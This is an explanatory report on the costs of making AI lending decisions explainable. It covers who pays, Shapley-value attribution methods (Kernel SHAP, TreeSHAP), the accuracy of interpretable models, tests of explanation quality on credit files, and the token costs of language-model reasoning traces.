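# Who Bears the Cost of Making AI Decisions Explainable, and How That Shapes Adoption

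## What explaining an AI decision involves and who could pay for it

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them. Explaining such a decision means telling a person why the system reached a particular result. According to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020), researchers were already studying explanation in the 1970s, in expert systems, which are programs that follow hand-written rules. Interest revived around 2016, when engineers needed tools to make sense of neural networks (models that form their own internal rules from data) and the European Union adopted its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) found that AI systems could generally provide the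 explanations the law expects of humans, though doing so was sometimes onerous, and acknowledged that there was little data on what these explanations cost.

In a typical case, an applicant asks a bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank enters her details into a scoring model it bought from a software company. The model calculates a score from a fixed list of facts (income, debts, payment history). Her score is below the bank's cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan. The software company is the developer, the bank is the deployer, and the applicant is the affected person. She wants to know why she was refused, and someone has to pay for producing the explanation.

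### Three things called transparency

A person refused credit most likely wants a reason. Doshi-Velez and colleagues hold that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. The main factor may be payment history for one applicant and insufficient income for another. If the bank names income and her income later rises, she can reasonably expect a different answer. The bank can test a factor's effect without examining the model's inner workings, by changing that input, holding the others fixed and checking whether the score changes.

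A human loan officer can usually give her reasons afterwards, but a bank that uses a scoring model has to plan for explanations in advance. The model keeps no record of a decision unless someone designed it to, so the bank has to store the inputs, run a method that finds the factors that mattered, and pay someone to turn the result into a letter the applicant can use. US lenders already send statements of reasons, called adverse action notices. In the EU, the AI Act's right to explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, entitles people to clear and meaningful explanations from the deployer when certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, contribute to a decision that seriously affects them. The rules for those systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

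The developer writes technical documentation for regulators and for customers such as the bank, and the applicant will probably never see it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists, among other things, the system's general logic, the origin of its training data, its accuracy for specific groups of people, signed and dated test reports, and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the developer to have all this ready before the system goes on the market and to keep it current, with a simplified option for smaller firms. Most of the expense comes with each system and each new version, regardless of how many loans the bank refuses, so a developer with two hundred client banks can spread it much more thinly than a developer with two.

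Inspection means that somebody can examine how the model works. Raw access may not help much. Beaudouin and colleagues note that a firm can make information available as it stands without making it comprehensible, and that source code contributes little to most explanations of machine learning. Useful inspection therefore requires either that the developer admit auditors or that the bank use an interpretable model. For audits, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that the parties settle the scope, the access rights and the level of disclosure. An interpretable model is simple enough that its structure shows how it reaches a result, such as a table of points for income and payment history.

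Legal scholars disagree about whether a reason is worth much without inspection. Babic and Cohen (2023) call the usual explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design" because they produce their explanations after the fact. They prefer interpretable models where those are appropriate, but concede that such models can perform worse. Doshi-Velez and colleagues partly address the problem with a test in which someone slightly alters the applicant's data and counts how often the model does what the explanation predicts. This makes an unfaithful explanation detectable, but requires more testing.

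Paying for one of these products does not provide the others. A developer could complete every heading of Annex IV, and the bank could still be unable to tell the applicant why it refused her. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) attributes part of this problem to the legal split between developer and deployer, which obscures how the system, its use and the people it affects are related.

### What the explaining costs

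Beaudouin and colleagues list seven kinds of cost: designing the explanation function, lost predictive accuracy, storing logs, exposing trade secrets, conflict with other aims such as security, less freedom to decide differently in future, and slower innovation. They give no general estimate for any of them and suggest rating each as low, medium or high. Their list leaves out computing, though engineers often raise it first. Explaining a single refusal with an attribution method, which divides a score among the applicant's inputs, can take a great many calculations.

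How much the cost of running explanations matters depends on scale. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed twenty finance professionals, most of them in Europe, for *Trade-offs in Financial AI*. One described looking for a change that would reverse a decision as "a very expensive search if it's a big model". Another, whose firm used AI on a smaller scale, saw no major cost from running explanations. How much delay matters depends on the use. A bank that screens card payments for fraud has almost no time to spare, while a loan applicant will hardly notice a few more seconds. The longer waits come from bureaucracy. Evite and colleagues cite earlier research in which organisations feared that a more complex model would trigger a lengthy approval process with their supervisor.

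Staff time is easier to overlook than computing. One interviewee who had built a credit model showed business colleagues charts of what drove its scores. The colleagues were used to the coefficients of older statistical models and could not follow the charts, so the interviewee sorted them by hand into verbal categories that matched how the colleagues already thought. Others used language models to put the numbers into plain words, but one interviewee said this needed constant manual checking. More efficient software would remove only part of this work.

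Lost accuracy can be the largest cost if the bank has to replace its model with a simpler one. In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Zhang (2025) measured such a loss in retail, using a trial with 176,961 households in which a shop mailed out a $10 discount at random. Zhang compared the most profitable black-box rule for choosing whom to mail (a rule whose workings nobody can read off directly) with the most profitable rule that fits into one sentence of three clauses. The one-sentence rule earned 23 cents less per customer, a loss of 7.5% of profit. This standard is more demanding than the one for loans, since staff must be able to state the entire rule, while a loan applicant needs only the reasons for her own refusal. But a loan that goes bad costs far more than a discount sent to the wrong household.

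A less accurate lender also refuses people who would have repaid. The interviewee with the charts credited an opaque model, which used data such as app logins and cash-machine use, with expanding a bank's credit card base by 40% within its normal appetite for risk. This is one person's account of one bank, but it suggests that some of the newly accepted customers would lose out if the bank went back to a simpler model.

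Firms cite trade secrets more often than the risk warrants. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case before the EU's Court of Justice, an algorithm rated a woman as financially unreliable when she wanted a phone contract. The company that held her data refused to explain the decision, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. The Court required it to explain the procedure and principles behind the result, according to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) by BEUC, the European consumer federation. A bank can find the reasons for a decision by varying the model's inputs, so its letter to the applicant need not reveal how the model works. The concern is justified when the model itself is inspected, and Beaudouin and colleagues expect that too much disclosure could hurt small competitors more than big ones.

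Gaming, where applicants change their behaviour to get a score they do not deserve, is also a narrower problem than it sounds. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, gives three conditions that must all hold: people can change the factor in question, they can change it easily, and the change does not improve their actual standing. Paying off a debt fails the third condition because it makes the applicant a better risk. App logins could meet all three, because if the bank told people that frequent logins raised their score, anyone could log in more without becoming a better risk. The danger of gaming therefore depends heavily on which factors the developer chose to put into the model.

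The remaining cost is paperwork. Besides the developer's documentation, the bank needs a log of each decision so that it can explain refusals later. Beaudouin and colleagues describe logging as straightforward but very costly, and note that it is in tension with privacy law, which generally wants personal data deleted as soon as possible. A written reason also constrains the bank slightly, because telling an applicant that her income was too low partly commits it to lending to her when her income rises.

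It is unclear which of these costs stops firms from explaining AI decisions. The UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) and its national institute for AI (The Alan Turing Institute) held three industry roundtables in 2019. According to their *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), participants at the executives' roundtable suggested that some organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse, and that cost and resources were more likely the real obstacle. Beaudouin and colleagues cite this as the main reason firms do not explain AI decisions, but one roundtable is weak evidence for that claim. The finance professionals whom Evite and colleagues interviewed generally treated cost and speed as secondary to accuracy and compliance. Both findings can be right if banks find the money because supervisors press them to, while firms without that pressure do not. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency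 in Practice*, which drew on surveys and interviews with 59 builders of AI systems, likewise found little motivation or incentive for transparency.

### When the cost is worth paying

Beaudouin and colleagues argue that an explanation is socially useful only if its total benefits to society exceed its total costs, and that the benefits grow with the harm the system could do. This test easily justifies a detailed inquiry into a serious accident, but not a detailed account of why Netflix recommended a series. Doshi-Velez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking when people expect reasons from one another. They find three conditions: the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would allow someone to act on it, and there is some ground to suspect an error. A refused loan meets the first two almost by definition. The grounds for suspecting an error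 vary, but they are strong if, for example, the lender never looked at the applicant's credit report. They add that society may accept a slightly less accurate loan system if people can verify that it does not discriminate.

Members of the public seem to weigh things in much the same way. The ICO and the Turing Institute asked two citizens' juries, 36 people in all, to choose between three imaginary systems: one 75% accurate with a full explanation, one 85% accurate with a partial explanation, and one 95% accurate with none. For stroke diagnosis and kidney matching, most jurors chose the most accurate system. For job shortlisting and choosing offenders for rehabilitation, most gave up ten or twenty percentage points of accuracy to get reasons, which people could use to challenge the decision or do better next time. Nobody asked the jurors about loans, but a refused borrower is more like a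 rejected job candidate than a stroke patient. The organisers conceded that the choice was artificial, since accurate systems can often come with explanations too.

A sum of this kind adds together everyone's gains and losses, so it can show that explaining refusals is worthwhile for society as a whole even if the bank loses money on every letter it sends.

### Who could pay

Economists distinguish between who is legally required to pay a tax and who ends up poorer because of it, and the same distinction applies to the cost of explaining AI decisions. Legal incidence falls on the party that the law requires to provide the explanation, which therefore pays first. Economic incidence falls on whoever is worse off once prices, wages, contracts and the choice of products have adjusted.

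An example with invented figures shows the difference. A bank receives 1,000 loan applications and refuses 400. Explaining each refusal costs €15, or €6,000 in total. The law requires the bank to provide the explanations, so the legal incidence falls entirely on the bank. The bank then adds €8 to the fee on each of the 600 loans it grants, and all 600 borrowers still take their loans. Borrowers now pay €4,800 of the cost and the bank pays €1,200, so the pass-through, the share that the bank recovers through its price, is 80%. The accepted applicants therefore pay most of the cost of explanations that go only to the refused applicants, who pay nothing.

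The bank or its other customers may therefore bear the cost. The developer pays if it builds the explanation function and cannot charge the bank for it. An insurer pays if it has covered the bank against claims over decisions the bank cannot justify, at least until it raises its premiums. Taxpayers fund the regulators and courts that check explanations, and they pay directly when a public agency deploys the system.

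Reading an explanation and acting on it also takes the affected person's time, even when the explanation is free. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) reviews research on media recommendations and search suggestions, which found that the effort of understanding an explanation can outweigh its benefit. For a loan decision, the benefit probably outweighs the effort.

### What it costs not to explain

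Suppose the scoring model rejected the applicant because her file contains somebody else's debt. Unless she is told the reason, she does not know there is anything to correct. She borrows elsewhere at a higher rate or goes without, and the same mistake may affect her application to the next lender. BEUC's central argument for a right to explanation is that people who cannot see how a decision was made cannot detect errors or discrimination, and that a right to complain is of little use to someone with nothing specific to complain about. If she appeals anyway, she spends time and perhaps money on legal fees for a case she is badly placed to win.

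The bank also loses the interest from a borrower who would have repaid. Without records, it cannot trace the cause of the error, so it may make the same one again. Statistics can partly substitute for explanations. A bank or regulator can find bias by comparing approval rates for men and women in otherwise similar cases. But as Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe, such statistics cannot settle whether a particular decision was wrong, which is what this applicant needs to know.

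A bank pays to explain its decisions, but most of the harm from leaving them unexplained falls on people outside the bank, so a bank left to itself will probably explain too little. A legal duty to explain changes this only if breaking it is expensive. Zhang works through an example with 10 million customers, where a fully explainable rule costs the firm $2.3 million a month in lost profit. The firm would otherwise risk a GDPR fine of about $20 million with a 10% chance of enforcement, an expected penalty of $2 million. The loss is monthly, while the fine has no stated period, and the loss would shrink if regulators accepted reasons for individual decisions instead of a one-sentence rule. Still, if a lender did the same arithmetic and chose to risk the fine, the applicants it refused would bear the harm of unexplained decisions.

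## The cost of explaining a scoring model: computing time or lost accuracy

A bank that decides to explain its refusals can keep its black-box model and add an attribution method, which takes computing time, or replace the model with an interpretable one, which may be less accurate. Attribution now takes very little computing time for the tree-based models popular in lending, while the loss of accuracy depends mostly on which interpretable model the bank picks. Either way, staff still have to turn the model's numbers into reasons an applicant can read, and that work may well cost more than the computing.

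### How Shapley values divide a score

The best-known attribution methods come from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In a scoring model the inputs are the players, and the amount to divide is the gap between an applicant's score and the average score.

Suppose the average score is 600 and the applicant scores 540. The model has two inputs, income and payment history. The expected score is 580 with only her income filled in and 570 with only her payment history. If income comes first, it takes off 20 points and payment history takes off the other 40. If payment history comes first, each takes off 30. Averaging the two orders gives 25 points to income and 35 to payment history, which add up to the 60 points she is below average.

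For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input j is:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all inputs, S is any subset that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the expected score when the model has the applicant's values only for the inputs in S. The term in square brackets is the change in expected score from adding input j. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

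Shapley values always add up to the whole gap, and two inputs that contribute equally to every subset receive equal shares. According to *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), no other way of dividing the gap satisfies all of Shapley's conditions.

The sum is slow to calculate because it needs v(S) for every subset. Each input is either in a subset or out of it, so every extra input doubles the number of subsets, and n inputs have 2ⁿ. Two inputs have 4 subsets and 20 inputs have 1,048,576. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) built a credit model with 652 inputs. Its number of subsets has 197 digits.

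Computing v(S) for even one subset takes many runs of the model. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the software fills them in with values from other applicants (the "background rows"), runs the model once for each row and averages the scores. With 20 inputs and 100 background rows, an exact explanation of one refusal would need about 105 million runs.

### Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), reduces the computation by sampling. The software draws a limited number of subsets, finds the average score for each, and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts those averages from the presence or absence of each input. The method sets the weights so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if the regression covered every subset, so a sample gives estimates of those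 values. A usual setting for 20 inputs is about 2,088 subsets. With 100 background rows, that requires about 209,000 runs of the model, roughly one five-hundredth of the number needed for the exact calculation.

Kernel SHAP needs only the model's scores, so it works with any model. But the bank always has to run the model many times, and the result varies somewhat from one sample to the next. If two inputs matter about equally, the main reason given to the applicant could change when the bank repeats the calculation. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that the repeated runs and the sampling variation are drawbacks of every method that works with any model. The simplest way of filling in missing inputs also treats them as independent. It can combine one person's total debt of zero with another person's monthly repayments of €900, so the explanation rests partly on the scores of people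 who could not exist.

TreeSHAP avoids sampling but works only for tree ensembles, which are models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree puts an applicant through a series of tests, such as whether income is below €30,000, until the applicant reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Any path through a tree involves only a few inputs, so huge numbers of subsets end at the same leaf. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes how the algorithm moves down each tree and tracks the proportion of subsets that would reach each leaf, without listing the subsets.

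The running time of TreeSHAP grows in proportion to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and D the maximum depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, that is 100 × 64 × 36, or about 230,000 basic steps. Kernel SHAP would run the same ensemble about 209,000 times. Each run takes up to six tests in each of the 100 trees, for a total of up to about 125 million steps. These counts are rough, but TreeSHAP clearly needs hundreds of times fewer steps here, and it gives the same answer every time.

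The bank still has to choose between two versions of TreeSHAP. One fills in missing inputs from background rows. The other, the path-dependent version, uses counts of training cases stored in the tree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the two give different attributions whenever inputs are correlated, as income and debt usually are. The path-dependent version is faster and more widely used, but it can give different explanations for the same prediction from two trees that always produce the same results but are built differently. A bank that wants to avoid this has to accept the longer computing time of the background version.

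TreeSHAP does not work on neural networks, which include many of the newer models for tabular data. A bank that switches to one can go back to sampling, use approximations designed for networks, or train a tree ensemble to imitate the network and run TreeSHAP on the ensemble. The last option saves computing time, but the reasons it produces explain the ensemble rather than the network, so the bank has to check how closely the two agree.

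### Run times and who has to wait

TreeSHAP has become much faster in 2026. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) rewrite the Shapley value as an average over probabilities. The Shapley value of input j is its expected contribution when every other input is present with probability p, averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1. They found that eight well-chosen values of p are enough to match the precision of the software's output, however deep the trees are. XGBoost, a popular program for building tree ensembles, has replaced its older method with theirs.

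The table shows the times Wettenstein and colleagues measured for explaining 1,000 cases on an ordinary server processor. The census data have 14 inputs per person, close to the number in a simple loan application, and the images have 784 each.

| Model | Older TreeSHAP | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Census data, 10 trees, depth 6 | 0.004 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Census data, 100 trees, depth up to 28 | 0.609 seconds | 0.108 seconds |
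| Census data, 1,000 trees, depth 16 | 7.842 seconds | 1.308 seconds |
| Clothing images, 10,000 trees, depth 16 | 51.800 seconds | 5.639 seconds |

Even the older method took only about eight thousandths of a second per person for the largest census model. Across twelve test models, the median speed-up was 3.84 times.

Very deep trees take longer to explain. On five text-classification tasks with trees up to 100 levels deep, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP took between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per case. An earlier variant, Linear TreeSHAP, took 7 to 87 milliseconds, but its rounding errors can become large. Trees this deep are unusual in lending, and even 1.7 seconds would be tolerable for most credit decisions.

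Even in a live fraud check, where time is shortest, the bank needs only the score to decide on a payment. It can calculate the explanation afterwards, and only for the payments it blocks. Speed becomes a problem only if the decision depends on the explanation, for instance if a fixed rule releases any payment blocked for a harmless reason.

More commonly, a human reviewer uses the explanation. Suppose Kernel SHAP needs 209,000 runs of a black-box model and each run takes a tenth of a millisecond. The reviewer waits about 21 seconds for each explanation, or 35 minutes over a day of 100 cases. That wait is expensive in wages, but the bank can avoid most of it by preparing the explanations while the cases are in the queue.

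Computing time hardly matters for a letter that goes out days later. At 21 seconds each, explaining the 400 refusals in the earlier example takes about two hours and twenty minutes. If a server costs €1 an hour, computing accounts for less than one cent of the assumed €15 total per letter. With TreeSHAP, the whole batch could finish in under a second. Blattner and colleagues judged the explanation tools in their tests fast enough for online lending.

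More demanding explanations would take more computing. Sometimes two inputs matter only in combination, such as a late mortgage payment and a large balance. Wettenstein and colleagues measured how long it takes to attribute scores to pairs of inputs. For just 100 people in the largest census model, the older method took 32.5 seconds and theirs took 2.4 seconds. One of Evite and colleagues' interviewees noted that searching for changes that would reverse a refusal also takes a lot of computing. A law that required either kind of explanation would raise the computing bill, though probably not enough to trouble a large bank.

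### How much accuracy an interpretable model loses

The conventional view is that models that are easier to explain perform worse. *Explainable AI for Financial Risk Management* (Bowden, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) calls this trade-off "inevitable". It describes linear and rule-based models as the easiest to explain and the weakest in performance, and deep neural networks as the hardest to explain and the strongest.

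The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected this view in a widely read 2019 paper, arguing that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. She held that when the data consist of meaningful inputs in a table, the best interpretable models are usually about as accurate as the best black boxes. She also argued that a separate explanation can never be fully faithful to the model, because a fully faithful one would reproduce the model and make the original unnecessary.

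Studies of credit data give Rudin's view considerable support. She was part of a Duke University team that built an interpretable model for a competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) concluded that FICO's data did not seem to require a black box for good performance, but left open whether the same holds elsewhere in finance. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) compared a traditional scorecard with boosted trees (ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it) on public credit bureau data and found that the scorecard did surprisingly well.

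*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) suggests a compromise. It uses SHAP to find the most important inputs of a black-box model and then trains an interpretable model on those alone. On loans from the online lender Lending Club, a model with 10 inputs, 88.5% fewer than the black box, performed about as well. The developer runs SHAP once, while building the model, and the bank does not need to run it for each refusal.

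Tests on public datasets may overstate how well simple models perform, because somebody has often already condensed the raw records into a few useful inputs. Blattner and colleagues used much richer data. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Their XGBoost boosted-tree model reached 0.871, compared with 0.820 for logistic regression, the standard statistical method in credit scoring.

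That gap comes partly from the data each model received. The boosted trees had 652 inputs and the logistic regression had 44. Several software companies also built models on the same data, and one used just 20 inputs and a method intended to be easier to interpret. The published results do not link scores to companies, but the lowest of the six company models scored 0.844, so the 20-input model beat the logistic regression with fewer than half as many inputs.

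A fairer comparison gives both methods the same data. FinRegLab, the American non-profit that ran the earlier tests with Stanford researchers, made this comparison in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), using credit bureau records and bank account data. XGBoost was up to 2% more accurate than logistic regression. In simulations, this raised approval rates by as much as 4% without increasing the lender's default risk. FinRegLab calculates that a 4% increase would mean about two million more credit card accounts a year in the United States. These figures are the top of the range, and the models only approximate those that lenders use.

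Some interpretable models are better than logistic regression, however. An explainable boosting machine, for example, learns a separate curve for each input, such as one that shows how risk falls as income rises, and adds the curves together. It uses the same boosting technique as XGBoost but trains on one input at a time, so anyone can see how each input affected a score. A developer can also force a curve to move in only one direction. This prevents odd results, such as a higher income counting against an applicant because a few high earners in the training data defaulted.

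The profit a bank gives up by using an interpretable model depends on which models it compares. In a simulation of one-year credit to European companies, using data from 2020 and 2021, the most profitable model, a neural network, earned 0.14 to 0.21 percentage points a year more than the best interpretable model. On a loan book of €1 billion, that is €1.4 million to €2.1 million a year. The gap disappeared when the comparison left out neural networks, because the interpretable models that add up curves earned at least as much as the boosted trees. Requiring some of those curves to only rise or only fall did not reduce returns.

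The simulation assumed that every approved borrower would accept the interest rate offered, and both years fell in the pandemic, so the amounts are uncertain. XGBoost had the best AUC, but the neural network made the most money despite having one of the worst AUCs. A lender therefore has to simulate the loans it would make under each model to estimate how much money a small loss of AUC would cost it.

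IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* describes a milder option, in which a developer keeps the black-box technique but restricts what the model can learn. The restricted credit model was easier to explain and lost accuracy only in the second decimal place. IE University still considers this loss a real concern because misclassifying even a small percentage of loans can be expensive.

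Rudin seems to be mostly right that a bank with ordinary credit data loses little accuracy by choosing a good interpretable model over boosted trees. Her argument is weaker for neural networks, and for a very large lender even a tiny loss of accuracy can cost more than running explanations. An interpretable model removes the need for an attribution method and for checking it, but the bank must still write to applicants and decide which inputs to name and how to describe them.

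### Testing the explanations on real credit files

A bank that keeps a black-box model needs to know whether the explanations of its decisions are any good. Blattner and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of this for lending. They used a US credit bureau's records on people who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. The data covered about 650,000 applications, split roughly in half between training and testing. They counted a serious delinquency, a bankruptcy or a written-off card debt within two years as a default, and about 15% of the borrowers with known outcomes defaulted.

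The researchers then took 3,000 applicants who would have been refused because the XGBoost model put their chance of default above 10%. Five technology companies used their own tools to name the four inputs that drove each refusal, since US notices normally give no more than four reasons. The research team added four free tools. Most of the tools used SHAP, and the rest used LIME, which fits a simple model to approximate the XGBoost model for cases close to one applicant.

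Nobody knows the true reasons for a black-box score, so the team devised indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs. If those inputs drove the refusal, the model should refuse these "neighbours" as well. As a baseline, the team matched applicants on four inputs chosen at random, and the model accepted 33% of those neighbours.

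For the complex models, the best group of tools did far better than this. They ranked inputs by how much each one raised the predicted risk, and the model accepted an average of only 4% of the neighbours they identified. LIME tools averaged 28%, barely better than chance. Two other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could select inputs that had helped the applicant, and the model accepted 15% to 24% of their neighbours. The difference between a good SHAP explanation and a mediocre one therefore came partly from how a programmer sorted a list, which takes no extra computing but is easy to get wrong.

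The second test changed the four named inputs in the applicant's favour and recalculated the predicted risk of default. With the best SHAP tools, the risk fell by about 4 percentage points on average, and about 13% of refused applicants were now accepted, compared with 2% after changing four random inputs. With the LIME tools, the risk rose slightly on average.

These results are good news for banks that want to keep black-box models, but less so for applicants. A complex model would usually still refuse an applicant who is told four reasons and improves on all four, because each of its hundreds of inputs has only a small effect. The test somewhat exaggerates the problem because it changed only those four inputs, whereas someone who pays off a card also improves her total debt, credit use and other related inputs. Many of the 3,000 were also far from the cut-off. Even so, an accurate list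 of reasons does not necessarily show an applicant how to get a loan.

The tests have other limits. The credit bureau hid the names of some inputs, so the companies could not use their knowledge of lending, and nobody translated the results into the wording of a real letter. JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard foundation were among the funders. The loan data are more than a decade old, but that probably matters little for whether a tool can describe a model.

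### From attributions to a letter

An attribution method produces a list of inputs and numbers. Staff have to make a series of choices to turn that list into a letter. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) and the Stanford tests describe these choices in some detail.

The bank first decides whom to compare the applicant with. Her main problem may be her income when she is compared with the average applicant, but a recent late payment when she is compared with people who only just qualified. US rules allow either comparison, so the bank has to pick one and apply it consistently. It also has to combine the model's reasons with any fixed rules outside the model. If the bank refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the bankruptcy is the reason for the refusal, regardless of the attribution method's results.

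Next, staff group related inputs. A complex model may have separate inputs for payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. Each may have a small effect, so a list of the top four could leave out all of them, even if late payments were the main problem. Adding their effects together under one heading gives a more accurate reason. In the Stanford tests, grouping also made the results of the better tools agree more often. But grouping requires someone who understands both the data and lending, and staff must assign each new input to a group.

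The bank then links each group to a reason code, a standard phrase such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Software can then apply these links automatically. Few of the companies in the Stanford tests offered this service, so a lender that buys an explanation tool may still have to do the mapping itself. Lenders need reason codes for logistic regression too, but a black box adds work because they must fit hundreds of inputs into the same few phrases. A standard phrase can also hide a combination of factors. FinRegLab gives the example of late mortgage payments that signal much more risk when the mortgage is large. Telling the applicant this would be more precise, but she might respond by paying down her mortgage and falling behind on other loans.

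In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders to validate the methods they use to explain complex models, which means checking that the reasons match what the model does. It did not say how to do this or how accurate the methods must be. One practical option is the neighbour test, which a bank can run on its own refused applicants. The bank has to repeat such checks whenever it retrains the model.

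A more profitable model may be harder to validate. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations* (Ballegeer and Bogaert, 2025) studied credit models that account for the cost of each mistake. These models saved money, but their SHAP and LIME explanations were much less stable, especially when defaults were rare in the data. A bank that adopts such a model gains on its loans but spends some of that gain checking why the model's explanations keep changing.

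The bank also has to log more than the decision itself. To reproduce an explanation a year later, it needs the applicant's inputs, the versions of the model and the reason codes, and the settings of the attribution method. With Kernel SHAP it must also store the background rows and the random seed, the number that determines which subsets the software samples. Otherwise a second calculation could produce different reasons from those in the letter. An interpretable model requires fewer records, since anyone with the inputs and the right version of the model can recalculate the score.

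Reliable public figures for the staff time are hard to find. As with technical documentation, most of the work is done once for each version of the model, so a lender with few refusals pays more per letter. If grouping, mapping and validation took 60 working days at €500 a day, each version would cost €30,000. A bank that refused 40,000 applicants with that version would pay 75 cents per letter, while one that refused 400 would pay €75. A small lender would therefore save far more per letter by using an interpretable model that needs less checking, even if a large bank with the same data would do better to keep its black-box model.

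## The cost of making a language model's decisions readable

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the applicant's whole file, including her payslips, her bank statements and a letter about a gap in her employment, and recommends whether to grant the loan. The language model can consider facts that wouldn't fit in a table, but its decisions are harder to explain. Attribution methods become computationally demanding or meaningless. The model can easily write an account of its own reasoning, but that account may leave out what drove the answer.

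### Why attribution does not carry over

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a loan file has 5,000 tokens, each one is an input, and the number of subsets in the Shapley formula has 1,506 digits. Sampling would shorten the calculation, but the results would mean little. The seventh input to a scoring model might always be income, but the seventh token in a file may be part of one applicant's salary and part of another's street name, so the bank cannot link that position to a reason code. A missing token also has no sensible replacement. Deleting "not" from "has not missed a payment" reverses the fact instead of removing it.

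The bank could treat whole documents as the inputs. Suppose the file contains 20 documents of 250 tokens each, and the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning every time it decides. Kernel SHAP would again need about 2,088 runs, each with half the file on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, a model for everyday work, costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, which includes reasoning (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). The runs would read about 5.2 million tokens and write about 4.2 million, so explaining one refusal would cost about $52. OpenAI charges only a twentieth of the normal input price for text it has recently processed (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026), but most of this bill is for reasoning, which isn't discounted.

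A cruder test is affordable. The bank removes one document at a time, asks for a new decision and notes which removals turn the refusal into an approval. Twenty runs on Sol would cost about 59 cents. The test fails when two documents contain the same bad news, because removing either one leaves the other. A language model may also answer differently when it reads the same file twice, so the bank would have to repeat the runs to be sure that the missing document changed the decision.

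### The price of a reasoning trace

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace looks like the explanation the bank needs, and the bank pays for it by the token. If each decision takes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, one million decisions take two billion tokens. The table applies Rojas's list prices for Sol and the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra. The price for the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna comes from *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026).

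| Model | Price per million output tokens | Reasoning for one million decisions | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $1,000 | 0.1 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $20,000 | 2 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $80,000 | 8 cents |

Having the model read the files costs another $10,000 on Sol, at 5,000 tokens per file, but the bank pays that with or without a trace. It would probably pay for most of the reasoning too, because reasoning is meant to improve the answers. The bank can't avoid reasoning with Astra, because OpenAI's system rejects requests that turn it off, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory. For a bank that has already chosen such a model, the trace adds almost no cost. The full $80,000 is a cost of explanation only if a model that answered without reasoning would have been accurate enough.

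Faster reasoning also costs more. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning take 20 seconds. TrustList reports that a bank that can wait pays half the standard price for Astra by submitting its decisions in batches. The fastest service costs three times the standard price and will cost six times from March 2027. From then, the reasoning for one million decisions would cost $40,000 if the bank can send its letters days later and $480,000 if it needs the fastest service.

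These sums are small compared with the cost of having people read the traces. A trace of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, which takes about six minutes to read. At $30 an hour, reading it costs $3 per decision, nearly 40 times the price of Astra's reasoning. The bank could have Sol condense each trace into a 200-token letter for less than a cent, but staff would still need to check a sample of the letters against the traces. The bank must also store the traces with its other logs, but a million of them take up only about eight gigabytes.

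### What the trace leaves out

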